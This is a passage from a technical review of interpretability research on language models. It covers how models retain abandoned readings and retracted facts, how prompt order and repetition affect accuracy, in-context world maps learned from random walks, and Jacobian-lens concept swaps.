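| Mistral-7B | 40% | 89% | −0.55 | +0.93 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 71% | 96% | −1.11 | +2.00 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1% | 194% | −0.72 | +1.55 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1% | 189% | −0.79 | +1.46 |

Replacing the states at "the deer" weakens the object reading on both measures. Replacing those at the main clause strengthens it on $S$ in every model, as expected if those states carry the adaptation. When processing later text, the models therefore get much of the abandoned reading from states computed before "ran" and the correction from states computed afterward. In two models, replacing the states at "the deer" only in the upper half of the network makes no difference, so these models must use the object reading from "the deer" in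 lower layers.

The 1% for the largest models is easy to overinterpret because, with only "the deer" replaced, the adaptation still lowers $L$. When Ding replaced both parts, 32% to 67% of the residue remained, depending on the model, so a substantial part of it doesn't depend on either set of states. One possible source is the comma, which has its own hidden states in the comma version.

A linear probe trained to tell objects from subjects at the noun was right 96% to 99% of the time, even on sentences with a comma, which it had not seen in training. But shifting the states toward "subject" along a single direction of this kind was better than random shifts at removing the residue in only three of seven models. The whole states clearly affect later text, but later text doesn't seem to depend on that one direction.

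### Corrected statements

A sentence can also correct an earlier one explicitly. Ding gave nine models 200 short texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday", followed by "To confirm, the meeting is on". In the control, the first sentence was "The dinner is on Thursday", so Thursday appeared just as often but never as the day of the meeting. In eight of the nine models, the retracted statement raised the log-probability of the old value relative to the new one by 0.6 to 2.3 nats more than the control did. In the ninth, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it lowered the old value by 2.2 nats relative to the control.

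Ding writes that eight models "still prefer" a value after the text corrects it, but this comparison can't establish that. A pull of 1 nat multiplies the odds of Thursday by 2.7, but Monday may still be far more likely.

Ding then blocked attention between selected positions to find how Thursday influences the answer. In six models, the answer didn't need direct access to the old statement. In Mistral-7B, for example, blocking that access left the pull intact, but blocking later positions' access to the old statement removed it. These positions include the correction, so the sentence that replaces Thursday with Monday also helps carry Thursday's influence to the answer. In the other three models (Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B), the pull fell by at least half when the answer could not attend to the old statement. The result in these three models resembles the garden-path result,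 where the model uses the original words again when it processes later text.

After enough updates, models do give old values as wrong answers. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave models long lists in which 46 categories, such as "visual art", kept receiving new values, then asked for the latest value of each. Average accuracy across 39 models fell from 94% with three values per category to 3% with 300. More than half of the errors were earlier values from the right category. Claude 4.5 Opus still did well, while OpenAI's o1 was among the worst at recalling the last value despite being excellent at recalling the first. In similar experiments in *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025), telling models to ignore earlier input helped only a little.

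Models can also overreact to a correction. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) asked ten open models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. They then withdrew the chosen candidate's priority. The models kept their answer only 46.7% of the time when that candidate also had the highest score and so was still the right choice, but they were correct 93.1% of the time when another candidate had become the right choice. A general reluctance to change answers therefore does not explain why old information persists.

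### Do the answers draw on the abandoned reading?

Ding's results seem to conflict with those of Hanna and Mueller, who found that the features behind Gemma-2-2b's reading of a garden path hardly affect its answers to questions about it. One difference is the task. Attaching a noun in a new sentence is close to what the model did with the first sentence, while a yes-or-no question requires it to turn a grammatical relation into a judgment. Ding's own data suggest that this difference matters. Across sentences, the tendency to answer "yes" to "Did the man hunt the deer?" was not positively related to the residue, with correlations between −0.30 and 0.15 in ten models. Both measures were reliable enough that noise is unlikely to explain the lack of a positive relation.

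Model size explains less. Ding patched models with up to 70 billion parameters, but also measured a residue of 0.65 nats in an unpatched Gemma-2-2b.

The measures differ more. Ding replaced whole hidden states and recorded shifts in log-odds, while Hanna and Mueller changed selected features and counted correct answers. A shift of 0.7 nats, about the size of the average residue, would lower the probability of "yes" from 70% to 54%, but the answer would still be "yes". The features may also miss part of the reading. Lubana, Rager and colleagues, including Mueller, point out in *Priors in Time* (2025) that standard sparse autoencoders treat each position as independent of the others. When they grouped the words of garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boat" by the similarity of their autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2b, they got the misleading structure. A method that separates what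 context predicts from what it doesn't gave the correct one. But similarity between words doesn't show what the model uses, and changing Hanna and Mueller's features did affect how the model continued a sentence.

Patching Gemma-2-2b could settle the matter. The experiment would replace the states at "the deer" with those from the comma version, then measure the object preference in a new sentence and the log-odds of "yes" to the question, using Ding's four-prime contrast for each. If both fall, the answers draw on the abandoned reading, and Hanna and Mueller's method failed to detect this. If only the object preference falls, the two results are compatible, and the states at "the deer" influence what the model writes next but not what it answers. The experiment should also switch off Hanna and Mueller's features at the same words. If the residue remains intact, these features don't carry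 the reading that persists, and their small effect on the answers doesn't show that the answers are independent of it. The lack of correlation in Ding's data makes it somewhat more likely that the two results are compatible.

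## Placing the question before or after the text

In the garden-path experiments, the question came after the sentence, so the causal mask kept it from affecting how the model read the sentence. If the question comes first, the model's hidden states for the text can depend on it. Putting the question first lowers accuracy in most of the models tested so far, even though a reader who knows the question knows what to look for.

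Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave multiple-choice reading tests to 21 open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2 families. Each prompt contained a passage, a question and four options, with the passage either before or after the question and options. They took the letter from A to D with the highest probability as the model's answer. Every model did worse with the passage last. Average accuracy was 69.26% with the passage first and 54.54% with it last, compared with 25% for guessing.

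### Three explanations

The gap may arise because models saw few prompts with the passage last during training. Instruction data more often puts the passage first, so this explanation predicts a larger gap in instruction-tuned models than in base models. In nine pairs of models, the gap averaged 14.1 points with instruction tuning and 14.7 without it. This makes instruction tuning an unlikely cause, but the base models may have learned the same preference from ordinary text. Adding five solved examples with the passage last raised accuracy by only 3.1 points, but some models gained much more (11 points for Qwen3-0.6B), so unfamiliarity may explain part of the gap.

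Models can still recall the options after reading a long passage, so forgetting is not the problem. When Ok and Lee asked models to repeat each option, the models did so word for word 94.7% of the time with the passage last and 93.5% with the passage first.

That leaves the causal mask. Suppose a prompt reads "Who has the drill? A: Ana. B: Ben. Ana lent the drill to Ben. Answer:".

1. When the model processes "Ben" in option B, the hidden states there can draw only on the question and on the options up to that point.
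2. If we change the passage to "Ben lent the drill to Ana", the right answer changes from B to A, but the hidden states of both options stay exactly the same in every layer.
3. These states therefore can't encode which option fits the passage.
4. The last position can attend to both the options and the passage, but the option states it finds there contain no trace of the comparison.

With the passage first, the states at option B can already encode that Ben is the borrower, and the last position only has to find the letter that goes with him. Ok and Lee express the problem with the passage last as

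$$I(h_O;C\mid Q,O)=0$$

Here $C$ is the passage, $Q$ is the question, $O$ is the text of the options and $h_O$ is the options' hidden states. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity gives about another. Given the question and options, the options' hidden states contain no further information about the passage.

When the options come before the passage, the passage's tokens can attend to them in every layer. The states at "Ben" in the passage could therefore encode that Ben is option B, so Ok and Lee are wrong to infer that the model has to do the whole comparison at the last position. The low accuracy does suggest that models make poor use of this ability.

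### Models without a causal mask

If the causal mask causes the gap, models that read in both directions should not have it. BERT and similar models had a gap of almost exactly zero, but their accuracy was between 21% and 24% in either order, so they were guessing and the order could not have affected their accuracy.

Better evidence comes from Flan-T5, which processes the whole prompt in both directions before it starts to answer. It scored well above chance, and its gap averaged 2.3 points. Dream, a diffusion model that can use both directions within a block of text, was right about 78% of the time, with a gap close to zero. FalconMamba-7B has no attention but still processes text from left to right, and its gap was more than 18 points. The gap seems to depend on reading in one direction, whatever mechanism the model uses.

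Ok and Lee also removed the passage entirely. Across the 21 models, accuracy was nearly the same without the passage as with it last. They take this as a sign that the models fail to use a passage placed last, but that is too strong as a general conclusion. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was right 75.5% of the time with the passage last and 66.4% without it. In another experiment, ten open models clearly used a passage that followed the question, though less well than one that came before it. They wrote free answers to questions about Wikipedia-style passages from the SQuAD 2.0 dataset. Their average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 61.2 with the passage first, 49.5 with the question first and 17.3 without a passage.

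### Blocking, patching and repeating

Ok and Lee then changed what the options could draw on. LogiQA contains logic problems from China's civil service exam, SciQ contains science questions, and the two RACE tests come from English exams for Chinese middle and high schools. These are the average accuracies in percent:

| Prompt | LogiQA | SciQ | RACE, middle school | RACE, high school | Average |
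|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage first | 39.08 | 94.16 | 74.32 | 69.48 | 69.26 |
| Passage first, options can't attend to it | 30.47 | 60.94 | 39.52 | 38.89 | 42.46 |
| Passage last | 32.94 | 86.89 | 49.57 | 48.76 | 54.54 |
| Passage last, option states patched | 35.18 | 87.64 | 62.22 | 56.94 | 60.49 |
| Passage last, options repeated after it | 35.62 | 91.80 | 63.55 | 59.65 | 62.76 |

Blocking attention from the options to the passage lowered accuracy to 42.46%, well below the 54.54% for the passage-last order. This is surprising because the options can still get some of the passage's content by attending to the question, which follows the passage in this order. The extra loss comes from the Qwen models, which lost about 40 points on average. The Llama models lost about 13 points and the Gemma models about 11, close to the 13 and 14 points they lose when the passage comes last. (The study's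 main text gives nearly equal losses for the three families, but its per-model results contradict this.) On SciQ, blocking lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 97.8% to 24.5%, although the model scores 93% when the options come before the passage, so blocking probably also disrupts the Qwen models in some other way. The Llama and Gemma results are therefore more convincing evidence that the gap comes from what the options can attend to.

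For the activation patching, Ok and Lee ran each model on both orders and copied the options' hidden states in the middle and upper layers from the passage-first run into the passage-last run. Accuracy rose by 6.0 points on average. It rose by 16.6 points in Qwen3-4B but fell by 5.6 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the Llama models as a group gained nothing. So in most Qwen and Gemma models, option states that take the passage into account are enough to restore part of the lost accuracy. For Llama, only blocking provides evidence, though that evidence is good.

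Repeating the options after the passage lets the second copy attend to the passage, and it needs no access to the model's internals. Average accuracy rose by 8.2 points, and all 21 models improved.

Chain of thought should help for the same reason, since the model writes its reasoning after processing the passage, the question and the options. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap from 14.72 to 7.47 points. The smaller gap is weaker evidence that reasoning helps than it appears, because accuracy was lower in both orders (58.11% and 50.64%). Ok and Lee scored these answers differently, though, so these accuracies aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The evidence is clearer for Gemini 3 Flash, which, with its built-in thinking switched off, scored 87.35% with the passage first and 75.50% with it last. When asked to reason step by step, it scored 92.90% and 90.93%. The gap shrank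 from 11.84 to 1.97 points, mainly because accuracy with the passage last rose by about 15 points.

### Questions before images

A vision-language model converts an image into hundreds or thousands of tokens and processes them in the same sequence as the words. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) compared placing the question before the image with placing it after, using five open models. Models answered less accurately when the question came first. They call this the question-first paradox, because knowing the question should help a model decide what to look for.

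One of their tests, NaturalBench, has items in groups of four, and a model gets credit for a group only if it answers all four correctly. Qwen3-VL-8B got 27.0% of the groups right with the question first and 35.1% with the question last. The difference was largest in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at 17.5 points. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "Yes" to everything when the question came first. Only Gemma-3-27B did equally well in both orders. It is the largest of the five models and the only one whose image tokens can attend to each other in both directions, so either property might explain the exception.

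How a model reads an input depends on whether it has already seen the question. Abhinandan and colleagues showed a model a photograph of a living room and asked either what sport was on TV or what the cat was doing. When the image came first, the model's hidden states for the image were identical for the two questions, as the causal mask requires. When the question came first, the cosine similarity between the two sets of states fell to 0.825 in the last layer, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The researchers also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the hidden states at other positions to see which words score highest there. For a picture of children running, asking first whether an adult was chasing a child changed the words at some image positions from "boy" and "running" to "ahead" and "chase".

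Much of the change has little to do with the particular question, however. In the living-room photograph, the two questions shifted the image's states in almost the same way, and only about 5% of the shift depended on which question came before the image. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found a similar effect with words. In all 16 models tested, a word's last letter was slightly easier to decode from the word's hidden states when the request for that letter came before the word than when the word appeared in a neutral sentence. But a follow-up found no reliable advantage over a prompt that began "In the word" and made the request afterward. Changing "The" to "In the" altered the states as much as the question did. An earlier question can always change the reading, but a change in the hidden states doesn't show that the model has read with that question in mind.

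To find out what the answer depends on, Abhinandan and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to either the question or the image, in every layer of Qwen3-VL-8B. They used 250 yes-or-no items, on which the model was right 57.6% of the time with the question first and 58.8% with the question last. Accuracy changed by the following percentage points:

| Attention blocked from the last position to | Question first | Question last |
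|---|---|---|
| Question | +0.4 | −5.6 |
| Image | −9.6 | 0.0 |
| Random text | +0.4 | −0.8 |

The answer depends on directly reading the question when the question comes last, and on directly reading the image when the question comes first. The model can still use the other part indirectly, as Abhinandan and colleagues acknowledge. With the question last, blocking the image doesn't lower accuracy, but the question's tokens have already attended to the image and can carry information from it. Image tokens that follow the question can likewise carry some of the question. The table therefore shows that the last position mostly reads whatever came just before it, and the lower accuracy with the question first suggests that too little of the question arrives through the image.

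Results from repeating the question support this explanation. When the question appeared both before and after the image, Qwen3-VL-8B got 35.0% of the NaturalBench groups right, up from 27.0%. The second copy comes after the image, so it can't change the image's hidden states. Those states were already good enough for the additional correct answers, so the errors it corrected came from the readout, not from how the model read the image.

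Repeating the image as well raised the score to 37.4%. On Winoground, a harder test of matching images with captions, the same model scored 22.3% with the question first, 31.8% with the question last and 40.3% with both the question and the image repeated. Adding up to 120 meaningless tokens after a question-first prompt left the NaturalBench score at about 27%, so extra length alone doesn't explain the gains. Repeating the question makes the prompt about 1% longer, while repeating the image doubles the memory needed for keys and values and quadruples the attention computation.

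### Reading the whole prompt twice

Repeating a text also lets a model process every word of the second copy with the whole text available. In a second copy of "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the hidden states at "the deer" can draw on "ran" from the first copy. *Just Pass Twice* (2026) uses each word's hidden states from the second copy to find names in text.

Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated each problem after the words "Read the question again". On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, this raised the accuracy of an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, from 19.5% to 24.8% without chain of thought and from 59.0% to 61.6% with it. Accuracy was highest with two or three readings and fell with more. The method did not reliably help later models. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication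 Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, tested it on 750 problems they checked by hand. Both sizes of Llama 3 improved, but GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus showed no significant gain. These models could reason before answering, and newer ones often do so without being asked.

At Google, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested prompt repetition with and without step-by-step reasoning in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*. They repeated the entire prompt for seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. When told not to reason, the models did significantly better with repetition in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and never significantly worse. The threshold for significance was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance would produce only a few such improvements. With step-by-step reasoning, repetition helped significantly in five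 of 28 comparisons, hurt in one and made no significant difference in 22. Leviathan and colleagues point out that a model often begins its reasoning by restating the request, so it already reads the request twice.

Without reasoning, repeating the prompt helped more when the answer options came before the question, as Ok and Lee's results would suggest. The gains were largest on a task designed to show the effect, in which the model is given 50 names and must then return the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21.33% to 97.33%. When the model processes the names a second time, it has already processed the question and can use it to find the right position. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not improve accuracy.

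The effect of repetition also depends on which part of the prompt is repeated. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) reports that repeating only the question made no difference on three question-answering datasets. The model doesn't reread the passage in that case, and repeating the question helps only if the model had trouble using it the first time, as in the image experiments.

Leviathan and colleagues found that repetition did not increase response time, because a model processes the tokens of a prompt in parallel. The exception was Claude models on very long prompts. Memory and computation still grow by the same factors as with a repeated image. In *PARTREP*, Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that full repetition raised the average score of Qwen2.5-3B on seven benchmarks from 66.9% to 68.5%, but lowered its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 62.5% to 60.3%. Gemma 4 also lost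 about a point on MMLU.

Their alternative is to repeat only the 15% of tokens that are hardest for the model to predict. This brought Qwen2.5-3B to 68.3%, almost the full gain, with 59.4% of the memory that full repetition needs, but it requires training a small additional network for each model. In prompts of 16,000 tokens, where memory use matters most, accuracy was 72.3% with or without full repetition and 73.2% for a version that repeated selected tokens together with their neighbors.

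## A map learned from a random walk but not used

A text can convey a layout without describing it. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then took a random walk on the grid, repeatedly moving to a random horizontal or vertical neighbor and writing down each word they reached. Llama-3.1-8B received only the resulting list of words and had to predict the next one, which could be any grid neighbor of the last.

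After about a thousand words, the model gives around 90% of its probability to valid neighbors. Park and colleagues averaged each word's hidden states over the last 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they vary most. With a long enough walk, the 16 points form a slightly distorted grid, most clearly in the upper layers. What the model already knows can persist alongside the new layout. When the words were the days of the week, rearranged on a ring, the two main directions still showed the usual order of the days, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth.

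The map formed shortly before the predictions became accurate, and Park and colleagues concluded that the map allows the model to do the task. If so, the model should also be able to use it to answer other questions about the grid.

### Measuring the map

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested this with two measures of how well hidden states match a layout. The first is Dirichlet energy, here in its normalized form:

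$$E=\frac{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\|h_i-h_j\|^2}{\sum_{i,j}\|h_i-h_j\|^2}$$

Here $h_i$ is the average hidden state of word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbors and 0 otherwise. The energy falls when the states of neighboring words move closer together relative to all other pairs. Without the division, it would also fall if all the states moved toward one point. The second measure, distance correlation, is the correlation, across all pairs of words, between the distance between their hidden states and the number of steps between them in the layout.

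Take three words on a line, in the order apple, sand, math, and suppose that each hidden state is a single number:

| | apple | sand | math | Dirichlet energy | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the text | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 | −0.5 |
| Later | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2/6 ≈ 0.33 | 1 |

In the first row, the squared distance is 4 between the neighbors apple and sand, and 1 between the neighbors sand and math. Apple and math, which aren't neighbors, add 1 to the total, so the energy is 5/6. In the second row, the distances between states equal the numbers of steps between them, so the correlation is perfect. Both measures describe what the model encodes, not what it predicts.

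### The same walk in two places

Lepori and colleagues used three sizes of Gemma 3 and one OLMo 2 model, with grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. For the lines, they listed random pairs of adjacent words instead of a walk. In their first experiment, they put the walk either in the model's own reply, as if the model had begun to write it, or in the user's message. In the reply, the model only had to continue the list, but when the walk was in the user's message, the model had to name the next word after several formatting tokens that separate the message from the reply.

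The models reliably chose a valid neighbor when the walk was in their own reply but struggled when it was in the user's message, even with walks of 1,500 words. Yet the two measures were about equally good in both conditions, and slightly better when the walk was in the user's message. The formatting tokens that follow the walk can't have damaged the map, because the causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting the representations of earlier ones.

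Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert in a given context if the model encodes it but does not use it there. They call it flexibly deployable if the model uses it in contexts other than the one that produced it, such as a new task. A map could therefore help a model continue a walk and still be inert when the model answers a question about the grid. These definitions are causal, but Lepori and colleagues did not change any hidden states. They found good maps alongside wrong answers and inferred that the maps are largely inert.

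### Two steps down

In their second experiment, which they call adaptive world modeling, the model has to do more than continue the walk. After the walk, the prompt lists pairs of words that follow an unstated rule, such as the second word lying two rows below the first. The model then gets a new word and has to complete the pair. Since the words are arbitrary, only the walk shows where each one lies.

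When the rule is "one step down", a model can do fairly well without understanding it, by picking a random neighbor from the walk. On the four-by-four grid, 12 words have another word below them. Each has two, three or four neighbors, so a random pick is right 33.3% of the time on average. The average is 31.2% on the larger grid, and 53.3% and 52.1% on the lines, where most words have only two neighbors.

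The open models got about 40% right on the four-by-four grid, with one-step and two-step rules alike. That is hardly better than the 33.3% they could get with a shortcut. Picking a neighbor doesn't work for two-step rules, but Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) point out another shortcut in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. The six example pairs use 12 of the 16 words and the new word is the 13th, so a model can rule these out and guess among the other three.

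When Lepori and colleagues stated the position of every word outright, accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the smaller grid. This suggests that working out the rule isn't the main difficulty. They also compared the hidden states of the same words in the walk and in the example pairs. The Dirichlet energy was higher in the pairs, meaning the layout was weaker there. So part of the problem is that the model hardly encodes the map at the positions where it has to work out the rule.

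GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models, all from 2025, were given the same test with walks of 1,500 words and could reason before answering. Several did much better than the open models on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models were almost perfect when the positions were stated outright; the GPT models were not given this control. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, the Gemini models often but not always mentioned a grid of the right size. A hint about the grid improved their answers but did not make them perfect.

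Gemini 2.5 Pro usually did worse when limited to 128 tokens of thinking, but Gemini 2.5 Flash often did better with no thinking. These models' hidden states aren't public, so it's unclear whether their errors come from failing to form a good map, failing to use one, or both.

### Did the map ever drive the predictions?

Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that Llama-3.1-8B can continue a walk without a map, by looking up what followed the current word earlier. Consecutive words in a walk are always neighbors, so if "sand" followed "apple" once, it is a valid next word whenever "apple" comes up again.

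Two kinds of attention head, which together form an induction circuit, carry out this lookup. (Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel with their own queries, keys and values.) Previous-token heads copy information about each word into the hidden state of the word after it. Induction heads then find the positions that follow earlier occurrences of the current word, and the model predicts the words at those positions.

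Arditi switched off the heads that do this most strongly. These are the approximate shares of probability that went to valid neighbors:

| Heads switched off | Probability of a valid neighbor |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

With 32 induction heads switched off, the predictions became poor, but the map was still visible in the hidden states. A map is therefore not enough for good predictions. Switching off the previous-token heads disrupted the map as well, which suggests that the map comes from these heads. They mix each word's state with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbor.

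The three words on a line show how mixing can create a layout. Start with states that have nothing in common, (1, 0, 0) for apple, (0, 1, 0) for sand and (0, 0, 1) for math. All the distances are equal, and the Dirichlet energy is 2/3. Now add to each state the average of its neighbors' states:

- apple becomes (1, 1, 0)
- sand becomes (0.5, 1, 0.5)
- math becomes (0, 1, 1)

Sand now lies exactly halfway between the other two. The energy has fallen to 1/3 and the distance correlation is 1, the same values as in the perfect map above, but no one has used the map for anything. Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors and got a clear four-by-four grid.

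Individual hidden states in Llama fit this account. When "math" follows "plane", the state for "math" tends to lie between the two words' averages. The full grid appears only when researchers average each word's states over many occurrences, so the model may not hold the whole map at any single position.

The account has gaps. Real heads transform the information they copy instead of simply adding it. Previous-token heads are active from the start of the walk, but the grid becomes visible only much later. In a preliminary test by Park and colleagues, changing the hidden states along the directions that show the map did affect next-word accuracy.

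In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that the map plays a role alongside the lookup. They gave Llama-3.1-8B grid and ring walks that ended in the same word, then copied the hidden state at the last position from the grid run into the ring run. At layer 30 of 32, this transferred 98.7% of the preference for grid neighbors. But a state so close to the output already contains the prediction, so copying it transfers the prediction however the model arrived at it. Copying the state also made the model favor neighbors that had never appeared together in the ring prompt. This isn't decisive either, because they had probably appeared together in the 1,400-word grid prompt.

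Their other intervention, adding the average difference between grid and ring states at the last position, is more informative. It moved the preference 45% of the way toward the grid, while random directions of the same size moved it by only 2%, so the model does use some information about which layout it has read. However, the intervention worked much less well for individual neighbors that had not appeared together in the prompt, where a map would be most useful.

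The lookup is another possible explanation for the result of the first experiment by Lepori and colleagues. The lookup can start at the last position when the walk is in the model's reply, because that position holds the walk's last word. When the walk is in the user's message, the last position holds a formatting token, so the model must first find the last word. If it fails at this step, its predictions get worse even if it doesn't use the map in either condition.

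Words two rows apart never follow each other in the walk, so a single lookup can't explain away the second experiment. The models encoded information that would have helped, but they did not answer well. If Arditi is right, though, the models had never used the map, which was a trace of the lookup, so their poor answers don't show a failure to reuse it.

### Solved tasks from other grids

Matsutani and colleagues placed up to 32 complete demonstrations before the actual task, each with its own walk, example pairs and correct answer. The words had different positions in every demonstration, so the model could not copy an answer. The demonstrations raised accuracy on the two-step rule in all the open models they tested, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Ministral families. Even demonstrations from grids of another shape helped Qwen. Lepori and colleagues had tried something similar with three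 demonstrations and found little benefit.

Demonstrations didn't improve the map itself. In the middle of Qwen3-4B, a linear probe for whether two words are neighbors had an AUC of 0.78 without demonstrations and 0.76 with 16. Both are well above chance, but even a model that used this map perfectly would make mistakes. The layout in the example pairs did improve, and the last position attended relatively more to the walk.

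To test whether the model now used the map, Matsutani and colleagues erased the probe's directions from the walk's hidden states in 20 rounds, much as in amnesic probing. For comparison, they erased random directions by the same amount. The table shows how much each erasure lowered the log-probability of the correct answer on the four-by-four grid:

| Model | Demonstrations | Map erased | Random directions erased |
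|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 0.117 | 0.221 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 0.106 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0 | 0.023 | 0.102 |
| Qwen3-14B | 16 | 0.026 | 0.039 |

Erasing the map did more harm relative to erasing random directions when the models were given demonstrations. This held in all 15 combinations of model and layout, and significantly so in 12. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that demonstrations make the models use the map more. But erasing the map did about as much harm with demonstrations as without them, with the harm increasing in eight combinations and decreasing in seven. The gap grew mainly because random erasure did less harm. The erasure was also incomplete, as a new probe on Qwen3-4B still reached an AUC of about 0.7. So we can't tell from this experiment how much the models rely on the map.

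Much of the improvement in the Qwen models came from learning to eliminate the words already used in the example pairs. Shuffling the final walk destroys the information about neighbors, but the models' accuracy was nearly as high with a shuffled walk.

Elimination explains less of the result for newer commercial models. GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus also improved with demonstrations, and GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% with 32 of them. Shuffling the walk clearly lowered the accuracy of all three, so they get information about the layout from the walk. Matsutani and colleagues turned reasoning off or set it to low and limited replies to 16 tokens, so these models may do better when they can reason at length.

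## Continuing a Spanish passage and naming its language

The random-walk experiments did not show whether the models ever used the map in their hidden states. But a model that continues a Spanish passage in fluent Spanish must be using information about the passage's language. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5 relies on a representation tied to the word "Spanish" when it names the language of such a passage, but not when it continues the passage.

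### The Jacobian lens

Their method starts from a tiny change to the hidden state at one position in layer $\ell$. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final hidden states at that position and at later ones. For very small changes this effect is linear, so a matrix of slopes, called a Jacobian, describes it. Gurnee and colleagues computed these matrices for 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each and averaged them:

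$$J_\ell=\text{average of }\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\text{ over texts and positions }t'\ge t$$

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, puts this one matrix in place of all the layers after $\ell$:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

"Norm" rescales the vector, the model's output matrix $W_U$ turns it into word scores, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the hidden state makes the model more likely to write, now or later. The logit lens is the same calculation without $J_\ell$, and it gives mostly noise in earlier layers.

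The slopes from a single text also depend on the task in that text. If the task is to give the first letter of a language's name, for example, a push toward "Spanish" raises the score of "S". Averaging over many texts largely cancels such effects and leaves the general tendency to say "Spanish".

Every token has its own J-lens vector, the direction that raises the token's score most on average. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of combinations of a few J-lens vectors with no negative weights. Allowing any number of vectors and any weights would make it practically the whole space, because the vocabulary has more tokens than a hidden state has dimensions. The J-space is not a linear subspace. For example, with three vectors in a plane and a limit of one vector per point, it consists of three rays from the origin, and the sum of points on two different rays usually lies on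 none of them.

The limit is typically 25 vectors, which Gurnee and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary". It comes from an estimate of how many vectors are active at once. Beyond about 25, adding another J-lens vector improves the fit to a typical hidden state no more than adding a random vector does. With this limit, the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in hidden states. A higher limit would assign more of each state to the J-space, so any claim about what lies outside it depends partly on the limit. The words are also meaningful only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network's layers.

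### Swapping Spanish for French

Exchanging two concepts requires only their two J-lens vectors, so the result doesn't depend on the limit. Let $V$ be the matrix with the vectors for "Spanish" and "French" as its columns:

$$c=V^{+}h,\qquad h_{\text{new}}=h+V(\sigma(c)-c)$$

$V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and $c$ holds the amounts of the two vectors in the combination closest to $h$. $\sigma$ swaps these amounts. Suppose the vector for "Spanish" is (1, 0, 0), the one for "French" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the hidden state is (3.6, 0.8, 5). This state contains 3 units of "Spanish" and 1 of "French". After the swap, it contains 1 unit of "Spanish" and 3 of "French", which makes it (2.8, 2.4, 5). The third number stays the same because both vectors are zero there.

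Gurnee and colleagues used eight short prose passages that never name their own language. They gave the model four kinds of task and swapped the language at the tokens of the question:

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Use the language to answer something else: a famous author, the word for "hello", the currency before the euro | García Márquez, "Hola", peseta | Victor Hugo, "Bonjour", franc |
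| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway through (with a French sentence inserted) | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, the swap changed the answers on essentially every trial in the first two tasks, where the model has to report the language or use it to answer another question, and made little difference in the other two. The language's name was about equally common among the top J-lens words in all four tasks, so the model encodes the name in each, but the swap gives evidence of use only in the first two. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache write that such an experiment "remains a dream for neuroscientists" (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

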